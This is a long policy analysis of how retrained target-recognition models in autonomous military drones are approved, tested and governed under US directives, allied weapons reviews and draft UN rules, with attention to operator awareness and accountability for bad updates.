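Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 65 out of 80, or 81 percent. Some scores were much lower when they trained ordinary models on real data. One model for predicting deaths in hospital improved overall after training on more data, but its compatibility score was only 40 percent. Developers can raise the score by penalising new errors more heavily during training. In the researchers' tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, while a strong one reduced it more. For a recognition model that people already depend on, a small loss of average accuracy is often worth accepting to avoid new errors.

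Operators can't be relied on to notice a model update without being told. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people match faces in photographs from the American Civil War. In each round, the software used either an old or a new face recognition model, and participants, who weren't told which, judged whether the model had changed since the previous round. They were right 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20. A change in how a drone's model labels half-hidden vehicles would be much harder to spot.

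### What should an operator know about an update?

At a minimum, the operator needs to know when the model changed and which version each vehicle carries. With four vehicles and an unreliable link, two may have the new model and two the old. An alert waiting on the screen may come from a version that is no longer in use, so each alert should show the model version that produced it.

Telling operators only that a new model has been installed isn't enough. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo identification website who knew that a new model was available but not how it differed. The users developed conflicting theories about which model handled hats, beards and facial features better. At least one thought the new model was faster, although the two models took the same time. An operator who misunderstands how a new model differs may check the wrong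 alerts.

The most useful information shows where the new model behaves differently, with examples. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways of presenting this information in *Assessing Policy Updates*. In their online experiment, 280 people corrected a program that moved around a simple grid, then judged whether an update based on their corrections had helped. One group compared the old and new versions in the same setting where they had given the corrections, and another compared them in the setting where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the program worse overall, the first group recognised this 42.0 percent of the time, and the second 72.7 percent.

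A team that retrains a model at the front to recognise a new enemy vehicle will naturally show the operator that the model now finds it. This resembles the demonstration that left most people in the experiment unaware of harmful updates. The team should also run both versions of the model on stored images and show the operator the worst disagreements, such as an ambulance that the new version labels an "armoured carrier". Asking operators whether a briefing was helpful won't reveal whether it worked, because the two groups in the experiment were about equally satisfied with what they saw. The experiment used a very simple game and no soldiers, so the size of the effect may be different for drone operators.

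A short update notice could contain:

- the vehicle types the team has added, removed or renamed
- three or four pairs of images on which the old and new models disagree most
- the number of independent pictures in the test, and the types of vehicle or weather it left out
- the expected change in the number of alerts
- the way to return to the old model, and any reason not to

Stating the number of test pictures is much better than using a phrase such as "extensively tested", which made people in the surveys more willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice.

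At eight alerts a minute, an operator who spends two minutes reading the notice will miss 16 alerts. A colleague should therefore take over, or the vehicles should suspend attacks, until the operator has read the notice and accepted the new model. If neither is possible, the team should install the update only after the vehicles return, unless the old model has a fault more dangerous than an unfamiliar new model.

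Software might also adapt its behaviour to how much the operator trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI assistant that did this reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the assistant had direct information about users' trust, which a drone's software would have to guess from the operator's actions.

### Do better models reduce human error?

Supporters of rapid updates can reply that people make terrible mistakes without AI, and that a better model will prevent some of them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Letting people overrule a machine can evidently lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

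Experiments also support the reply, although the gains can be small. In the photograph study, the new model alone found 76 percent of the correct matches, up from 54 percent for the old model. People working with the new model found 63 percent of the matches available in their search results, up from 56 percent with the old one, and made about as many false matches as before. The teams in Bansal and colleagues' study also improved when an update added no new kinds of error.

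But a better model can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose the old model mislabels 10 percent of objects and the operator catches half of those errors, so 5 percent get through. The new model mislabels only 6 percent, but the operator trusts it more and catches just one error in six, so 5 percent still get through.

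The argument for better models is therefore strong when a team has tested the update on each type of object, checked that the model has kept its old strengths, and given operators time to learn its new weaknesses. The argument is much weaker when the update arrives by radio during a mission, because there may be nobody who knows yet whether the new model is better, and the operator is still checking for the old model's mistakes.

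## When does a retrained model need new approval?

When a drone receives a model update by radio, its operator depends on someone else's decision that the new model is fit to use. US policy requires some testing for every change to an autonomous weapon, but senior officials have to approve the weapon again only if the change is substantial. The policy doesn't define "substantial". President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy in June 2026.

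Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone that attacks tanks and self-propelled guns without further human action. The enemy then starts using a rocket launcher mounted on an ordinary lorry, and engineers retrain the drone's model to recognise it. The drone can now attack a third kind of target, which looks much more like a civilian vehicle than the first two do.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

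The rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version that is still on an official website, so readers should check the date on any copy.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans and the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. In the second, they look for test results, trained operators, a finished legal review, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

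Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

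The first exemption matters most for retraining. If an operator picks every target, engineers can retrain the model to recognize the rocket launcher without senior approval, even though the operator may rely heavily on the model's label. The exemption doesn't cover a weapon with any mode meant to select targets itself. Commanders in the field must also make sure nobody modifies an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without approval.

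A weapon that has already passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". Whether the rocket launcher case requires a new review therefore depends on how officials worded the first approval. The launcher is outside the scope if they approved attacks on tanks and self-propelled guns, but if they approved attacks on "armoured vehicles and artillery", engineers could argue that the approval already covered it.

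It is also unclear whether new weights count as a change to the "system algorithms". Counting them is much more sensible because they determine what the weapon attacks, though an engineer could say that the algorithm is the same and only its numbers have changed.

Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them is substantial by itself. The directive's baseline is the weapon that officials approved, not the previous version, so a small update should still trigger a review if the total change is large enough. This works only if somebody keeps the approved version and tests the new one against it.

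The armed service that wants to update a model makes the first judgment about whether the change needs senior approval. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on this question, but only when asked.

Outsiders can't see how the Pentagon has applied these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report to Congress which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Lawmakers should know more, because the Pentagon has to send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

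The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver. The directive's testing rules still apply after a waiver. A new enemy launcher that is killing soldiers would be an obvious reason to request a waiver, so the testing rules may be the only check left on the most rushed updates.

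### What testing does a changed weapon need?

The directive requires that after a weapon's first operational test, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E". V&V (verification and validation) means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose, and T&E is test and evaluation. Testers must confirm that the change has not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools whenever feasible. The requirement applies regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon or whether DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, oversees the programme.

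The heavier requirements depend on the system's operating state, which the directive describes as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". If DOT&E directs it, each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

This wording suits ordinary software better than a learned model. A drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. After engineers add the rocket launcher to its targets, it still has the same three states, so on a narrow reading the extra tests don't apply. But the update has changed which objects make the drone switch from searching to attacking. On a broad reading, the weights are part of the system's status, so every retraining revises that status.

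The Congressional Research Service reads the directive broadly. On its reading, a weapon must go through testing again whenever its operating state changes, and machine learning is one possible cause of such a change. People sometimes attribute that example to the directive, but "machine learning" does not appear in its 2023 text. A programme manager who preferred the narrow reading would have some support in the directive's wording.

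It is also unclear whether "critical safety features" include the ability to recognise an ambulance. The phrase could mean only features such as the abort command and the boundary monitor. But another clause requires the services to monitor when design changes call for more tests to avoid "unintended engagements". The directive defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, which clearly covers mistakenly attacking an ambulance.

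The directive also treats fast retraining as a safety measure. Before fielding, officials must confirm that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must check that its autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is a good reason not to make approval too slow, because a rule that delays every update for months would also delay the fix if a fielded model attacked the wrong vehicles.

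The Pentagon's 2025 test guidebook advises programmes to plan for recertification after fielding. This certification covers matters such as safety and airworthiness and is separate from the senior review. The advice is sound, but following it requires testers, and DOT&E lost most of its staff in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

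### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Three months after that deadline, no new text appears to be public. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so lawmakers could have received a revision that the public has not seen. Until a revision is published, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

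In the memorandum, Trump asked for a directive that accounts for the fast pace of AI development and respects the chain of command. He did not mention retraining, the senior review or the exemptions, so it is unclear from the memorandum what a new directive would change.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier couldn't send a retrained model straight to a drone. The rule does not specify who in the government approves the change or what tests the model must pass. Trump also gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI, including methods for systems already in service. If officials publish them, these methods could matter more to a team with a retrained model than the directive does.

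Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the rewrite will weaken testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, is less concerned. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to protect the human role in law. A yearly review could be useful, since the rules mention "operating states" but not learning. Even so, Gallego's concern is reasonable because the memorandum emphasizes speed so heavily and nobody outside the Pentagon can yet check the result.

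Official reassurances are also an unreliable guide to the present rules. The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons with no operator in the loop, but a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### What would the 2027 defence bill change?

Congress could limit any rewrite of the directive by putting parts of it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence bill that would do this. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

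According to Liang, the draft would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. Operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would be especially useful for a model that changes often. If they included the model's version and a drone attacked a civilian lorry, investigators could find out whether last week's update was to blame.

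The House committee's version was looser. It told the Pentagon to update the directive itself and to consider many of the same issues.

House and Senate negotiators released a joint text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) described it as the final compromise, while Aviation Week used a more cautious headline, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). When released, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

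It isn't clear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons survived the negotiations. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on approving such weapons, though the rules could be elsewhere in the very long bill. That part does have sections on a store of test data, an alternative testing route for some programmes, and the "availability" of DOT&E's annual reports, which the office removed from its public website in July. These sections would affect how well anyone can check an updated model, with or without the Senate's rules.

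### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants to change who runs its drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new headquarters for uncrewed and robotic forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

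The command doesn't fully exist yet. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, and the Senate committee's draft would have done so. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's first funding was to come from a separate bill, whose passage was in doubt in October. The officials setting up the command wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

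The plan matters for retraining because the current directive mostly divides the work between the services and the regional commanders. The services develop weapons, test changes and ask for senior approval, and the regional commanders use the weapons within the limits of that approval. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so the same command might retrain a model, decide whether the change was substantial, and help put the model to use. Special Operations Command already combines several of these roles.

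If a single headquarters handled both model updates and decisions about their approval, it could keep one record of every model version and stop two services from repeating each other's mistakes. The risk is that the people under the most pressure to field an update would also decide whether it needed outside approval. A separate test team with the power to refuse a release would reduce that risk.

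### Legal reviews of a weapon that keeps changing

Senior approval is an American policy requirement. Many states have a treaty duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews, and the directive extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

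In such a weapons review, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The answers for a rifle will be the same in ten years, but the drone's answer to the last question depends on the model's weights, which retraining changes. If lawyers based their March review of version 12 on evidence that it rarely confused lorries with guns, their conclusion may not hold for version 20 in June, which has learned to look for launchers on lorries.

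Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advised states to review weapons again after modification. Its advice mainly concerned occasional, deliberate changes by engineers. Retraining a model to work in snow can also unintentionally change how it responds to ambulances, and the engineer may not know until somebody tests it.

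A review also can't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Even if lawyers have approved the drone for use against launchers, a commander still has to consider whether the road is full of refugees. To make that judgment, the commander needs some idea of how often the current version mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and a review of an old version may be misleading.

### Three ways to approve updates

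The simplest rule is to review every update. Lawyers, testers and senior officials would examine the model with the rocket launcher added. Until they approved it, the drone would keep its old model, and an operator could still select launchers by hand. Nobody would have to argue about which changes were substantial, and reviewers might catch an apparently harmless update that made the model worse at recognising ambulances.

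Reviewing every update is difficult because there are so many. If a force retrains 20 models weekly but can review only four updates a week, the backlog grows by 16 a week. After four weeks, 64 updates are waiting, and engineers have already replaced most of them with newer versions. Reviewers would soon face pressure to sign approvals without reading them. Requiring a full review of each update would in effect ban in-flight retraining.

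The second option is to review only major changes, as the directive does. This works fairly well for the launcher, because a new kind of target is easy to notice and should count as a major change. It works much less well when an update is meant to be minor. A model retrained for snow has the same list of targets, so it may go through without a review, yet it could mislabel far more civilian vehicles than the model with the launcher added. A better rule would define a major change partly by test results. For example, any update that did worse on a protected type of vehicle would need a full review, regardless of what the engineers intended.

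Under the third option, officials approve a range of changes before anyone makes them. US regulators already allow this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan covers the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the plan's tests. Congress put this arrangement into law in 2022.

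A plan for the drone might allow engineers to add wheeled rocket launchers under these conditions:

- The new model recognises the launcher in 59 out of 59 independent encounters.
- It labels none of 299 independent civilian lorries as a launcher.
- It does no worse than the approved model on ambulances and other protected vehicles.
- The camera, the terrain and the limits on area and time stay the same.
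- A named officer outside the retraining team checks the results and signs the model.

If the model passes, it can enter service the same day. If it fails, or if the team has only 20 pictures of the launcher, either the update goes to a full review or the model is limited to pointing out launchers to an operator.

To write the plan, officials must decide in advance how much error they will accept. A model that makes no errors on 299 lorries in testing could still have an error rate of 1 percent, which could mean two wrongful attacks in an area with 200 civilian lorries. A stricter limit would require many more test pictures. It is much better to set the limit before a battle than during one, when there will be pressure to approve the update.

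The Food and Drug Administration, however, expects planned changes to keep a medical device within its intended use. A company could plan to retrain software that finds lung tumours so that it works with a new scanner, but teaching it to find broken ribs would normally need a new application. Applied to the drone, the same rules would allow planned retraining for snow, nets or a different lens without a new review, but would usually require one for a new target class, such as the rocket launcher.

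There are good reasons to be at least that strict with weapons. Doctors can often find out later whether a tumour was real, while a drone's operator may never learn what the drone hit. Enemies, unlike tumours, can also change how they disguise themselves once the software improves. The medical regulator is independent of the manufacturer, whereas a defence ministry buys the weapon, uses it and approves the changes.

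Combining the three approaches would probably work best. A computer would test every update, a plan would cover improvements in recognizing targets that officials had already approved, and a new target class would get a full review unless the plan named it and set tests for it. Online learning would fit only the third approach, because it produces no release to review. Officials could reasonably approve it in advance for steering within fixed limits. The case for allowing it in a weapon's target recognition model is very weak, because the weapon could attack before anyone had tested what the model had learned.

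### Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across the armed forces, including unarmed systems that the American directive leaves out. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess a system's ethical and safety risks throughout its life, and the riskiest projects go to higher levels for approval, up to ministers.

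This is a sensible basis for models that keep changing, because the duty to manage risk continues after the system enters service. But the rules cover risk management in general and don't give a simple test for when a retrained model needs new approval. A team that adds a launcher to a model would have to judge whether the risk had changed enough to seek approval again, which leaves much the same uncertainty as the word "substantially".

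Military lawyers carry out Britain's weapons reviews separately from JSP 936 risk assessments, and advise at several stages of a purchase. A positive result in one process therefore doesn't replace the other. The ministry doesn't normally publish its legal reviews, so it is hard to know whether it has ever reopened one because a model was retrained.

Australia also has defence lawyers review new weapons, and explained its process to other states in 2018 during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2019 it described a wider "system of control", in which the legal review is one of many checks covering design, testing, training, orders and evaluation after an operation. This approach suits learning models because no single review has to predict everything. It would still need a rule requiring lawyers to review a model again after it changes. Without one, later checks may rely on a legal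 opinion about an older version.

### Whose review counts when an ally supplies the model?

Each state is responsible for its own review. If Australia loads an American model onto an armed Australian drone, it is adopting a new means of warfare and can't simply rely on the American review. That review is still useful evidence, especially if it comes with test results, but the lawyers who conducted it considered American legal obligations, an American vehicle and probably an American camera.

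The legal differences can affect the list of targets. The United States holds that some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil sold to fund it, can be lawful targets. Many of its allies define military targets more narrowly. A model with a "fuel tanker" label could therefore pass an American review, while Australian lawyers might insist that the label be removed or that an operator confirm each attack.

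Suppose Australia has reviewed the American model and the Americans then retrain it to recognise the rocket launcher. If the new version goes straight to Australian drones, an American team has changed what an Australian weapon attacks. Australia can prevent this by having its drones accept only models signed with an Australian key, and by signing each new version only after its own tests. Trump's memorandum gives the United States similar protection against companies and adversaries, but doesn't mention changes made by allies.

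If each country repeated every test, the partners would lose much of the time they save by sharing a model. They could agree on one change plan, with common tests and a common format for results, and each country could add its own conditions. For example, American lawyers might accept the launcher on the shared evidence, while Australian lawyers might ask for another 299 pictures of Australian lorries. The countries would need to agree on the plan and these conditions before a crisis, because an ally will find it very hard to refuse an urgent update during a battle.

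## How much human control do states demand over weapons that learn?

In September 2026 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that people should exercise judgment and control over these weapons, but not on how much control that means or whether a treaty should require it. No treaty has a specific rule for a weapon whose model changes after launch. The closest provision is a draft clause on "real-time machine learning", which would restrict a weapon that changes its own mission, but probably not an update that a team sends by radio.

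### Three phrases for human control

Campaign groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters usually mean that people must understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and be able to limit or stop it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of this control. An operator would need to know, for example, that the latest version confuses ambulances with armoured carriers, but not how the weights produce a label.

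The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. American officials told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch, without manually controlling the weapon. Liang notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would have made it more specific by requiring enough monitoring data for the people in charge and fail-safes that allow manual control.

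The AUKUS partners' phrase, "context-appropriate meaningful human control", combines the campaigners' words with a term from the UN talks. Britain explained at the talks that people must be able to make informed judgments about using a weapon and to control its effects, and that this depends on the context. Brazil added that the requirements vary with the system, its surroundings and its mission, and that states still have to turn the idea into practical measures (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Dstl used the AUKUS phrase in a release reporting that a team had retrained AI and put it onto drones, so the phrase presumably covers retrained models.

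Suppose a commander sends an armed autonomous drone into a valley for two hours to attack tanks. An hour later, a ground team retrains the model to recognise a rocket launcher on a lorry and radios the new weights to the drone. None of the three phrases mentions retraining, so the table gives a plausible reading of each.

| Standard | What it would probably require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
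| Meaningful human control | The drone suspends attacks until the commander knows about the update and its tested weaknesses | How much testing gives a "functional understanding" |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Someone with authority decides that attacking launchers suits the mission | Whether the decision at launch is enough if the orders already covered artillery |
| Context-appropriate meaningful human control | A person approves the update if the valley is empty, and perhaps each attack if civilians use the road | Who judges the context, and whether there is a minimum |

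Meaningful human control is the most demanding standard because it depends on what the commander knows. Under the American standard, the commander might never hear about the update, although the directive's testing rules would still apply to it. The AUKUS phrase could mean either standard, and the partners would need to agree on which one before sharing an armed drone.

### What does the draft UN text require?

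The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains four provisions that matter for learning models:

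- Nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require.
- States should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning".
- States should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.
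- States should ensure that people understand the weapon's abilities and limits, through testing, realistic simulations and training.

The machine-learning clause applies to changes made "by the system", so it would restrict online learning. It would probably allow a team to retrain a model on the ground and send it to the drone, because that involves human intervention. Software on the ground that retrained and released models automatically would be harder to classify, because the ground computer could count as part of the weapon. The draft defines an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components.

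The draft doesn't define "mission parameters" either, but it makes more sense to read the term as including how a model recognises targets. Another provision calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. If those were the only parameters, a model could learn to label ambulances "armoured carrier" without changing any of them, and the reference to machine learning would achieve little.

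The word "significantly" is another weak point. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported unease about it at a January consultation, and concern that AI systems are continuously updated. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep an assurance that "only a human" can change the target and mission parameters, which is a simpler and stricter rule.

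The provision on modifications would close much of the gap, because it depends on what a change does, whoever made it. It would cover the radio update if the new weights significantly changed what the drone attacks. The provision is clearer than the existing treaty duty to review new weapons. But under the draft, states only "should" carry out these reviews, and a team can't know how large an update's effect is until it tests the new model.

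### Consensus on the text, but not on its meaning

The group changed the draft again before adopting its report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript, the chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because they were ambiguous, though "material" has no fixed threshold either. The chair also removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war.

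In a United Nations transcript from the final day, the chair explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the system is capable of doing, not its intended purpose. A formation of vehicles that personnel have identified themselves is a "specific group of targets", but a class of targets from which the system picks is not, so a weapon that attacks any T-72 it finds counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

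At the same meeting, Turkey stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36D, which appears to derive from the machine-learning clause, to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Its examples, navigation and self-protection, were fairly modest, but the same interpretation might let a recognition model keep learning during flight, provided the official target list, area and time limit stayed the same. Turkey also said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard.

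The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", is apt because governments accepted the same wording but reserved the right to interpret it differently. The rule on learning is one of the rules whose interpretation matters most.

### Where do the Red Cross and the main states stand?

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force, "either by design or during use". The words "during use" matter because a weapon could be predictable at launch but not after an update. The ICRC warned in 2019 that systems which keep learning after they enter service are especially hard to predict.

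This wouldn't prohibit all retraining. If a team tested the new model and told the operator how it behaved, the operator could still predict its effects. Online learning in a target recognition model would be much harder to justify.

In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature". A tank always qualifies, but an ordinary lorry becomes a lawful target only when the enemy uses it militarily. Under this limit, a team could teach the drone to recognise rocket launchers as targets, but not ordinary lorries, even if some of them carry ammunition.

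China includes learning in its definition of the weapons it considers unacceptable. Its papers to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 list five features of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

A weapon apparently needs all five features to meet China's definition, so adding an off switch would take a learning weapon outside it, however unpredictable the weapon was. The definition shows that China sees self-directed learning as a danger, but it would prohibit very few weapons that an army would want to build. When the group's report came up in September, China welcomed it and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not restate the definition.

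Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Under Russia's approach, each government would decide whether its retrained models needed new approval. The United States also opposes immediate treaty prohibitions and prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

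Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Austria mainly argued that states need legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. This matters even among allies, since the AUKUS partners may share a model but have no common rule for approving its updates.

Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That figure isn't directly comparable because, according to Jurist, it includes states that are only open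 to negotiating an agreement.

Critics of new rules correctly note that the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. The prohibition would still apply if a bad update caused a weapon to attack ambulances. But those laws don't specify how much testing an update needs or who must know about it, and governments are most likely to disagree on these questions.

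### Can anyone foresee what a changed model will do?

Commanders must attack only military targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. The argument against changing a weapon after its review is that an update after launch can make the evidence behind those judgments out of date.

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC argues more broadly that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. This applies even if the model's weights never change. An artillery crew knows roughly where a shell will land, although defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that the crew doesn't know exactly what it will hit either. A drone with a recognition model, however, might attack anything in a 10-square-kilometre area that looks enough like a tank. The commander has to rely on the model's error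 rate, so an untested change to the model is more serious than a small change to a gun.

The best reply from supporters of frequent updates is that freezing a model doesn't keep it predictable, because distribution shift can change its error rate even when its weights stay the same. Suppose an approved model mistakes 1 percent of tractors for tanks in summer, and snow raises this to 5 percent. A rule that froze the model would keep the version that lawyers reviewed, but they would have based their opinion on the 1 percent error rate.

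Retraining the model on snowy pictures may help, but the team has to show that it did. If the retrained model makes no errors on 59 independent pictures of snowy tractors, the team can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 5 percent, which could still be close to the old model's rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is back to 1 percent, the level in the original review, the team would need 299 such pictures with no errors.

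A general claim that newer models make fewer mistakes does not justify an untested update. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm is similarly weak, because its delegate gave no evidence for it at the meeting.

Besides using an outdated model or an untested one, an army can also have the drone report possible targets to an operator until the team has tested the update. If the new launcher is already killing its soldiers, the army may suffer heavy losses during the delay, but waiting is usually better than letting the drone choose targets with an untested model.

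### Who is responsible for a bad update?

Suppose an engineer mislabels some training pictures, a tester leaves ambulances out of the tests, and an officer approves the new model. The team then sends the model to a drone that a commander launched an hour earlier, and the drone attacks an ambulance.

A state is responsible under long-established law for what its armed forces do, and it can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the model. The December draft also states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that people remain accountable for their decisions throughout a weapon's life.

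It is much harder to hold one person criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An honest labelling mistake wouldn't meet that standard, but an officer's decision to sign the model after seeing it fail the ambulance test might. The commander relied on good evidence about a model that was no longer on the drone, and may have done nothing wrong.

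Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that AI can create an accountability gap, where legal and moral responsibility don't coincide. They are particularly concerned about agentic systems, whose parts can interact in ways that nobody programmed. Their argument is therefore weaker for an ordinary update to a model, since people chose the pictures, ran the tests and released it. Investigators can trace those decisions if the team kept records.

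Militaries also made fatal data errors before they had learning models. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The aircrew attacked the target they were given. The United States apologised and paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed an officer. A state can therefore accept responsibility and discipline people without a war crimes trial.

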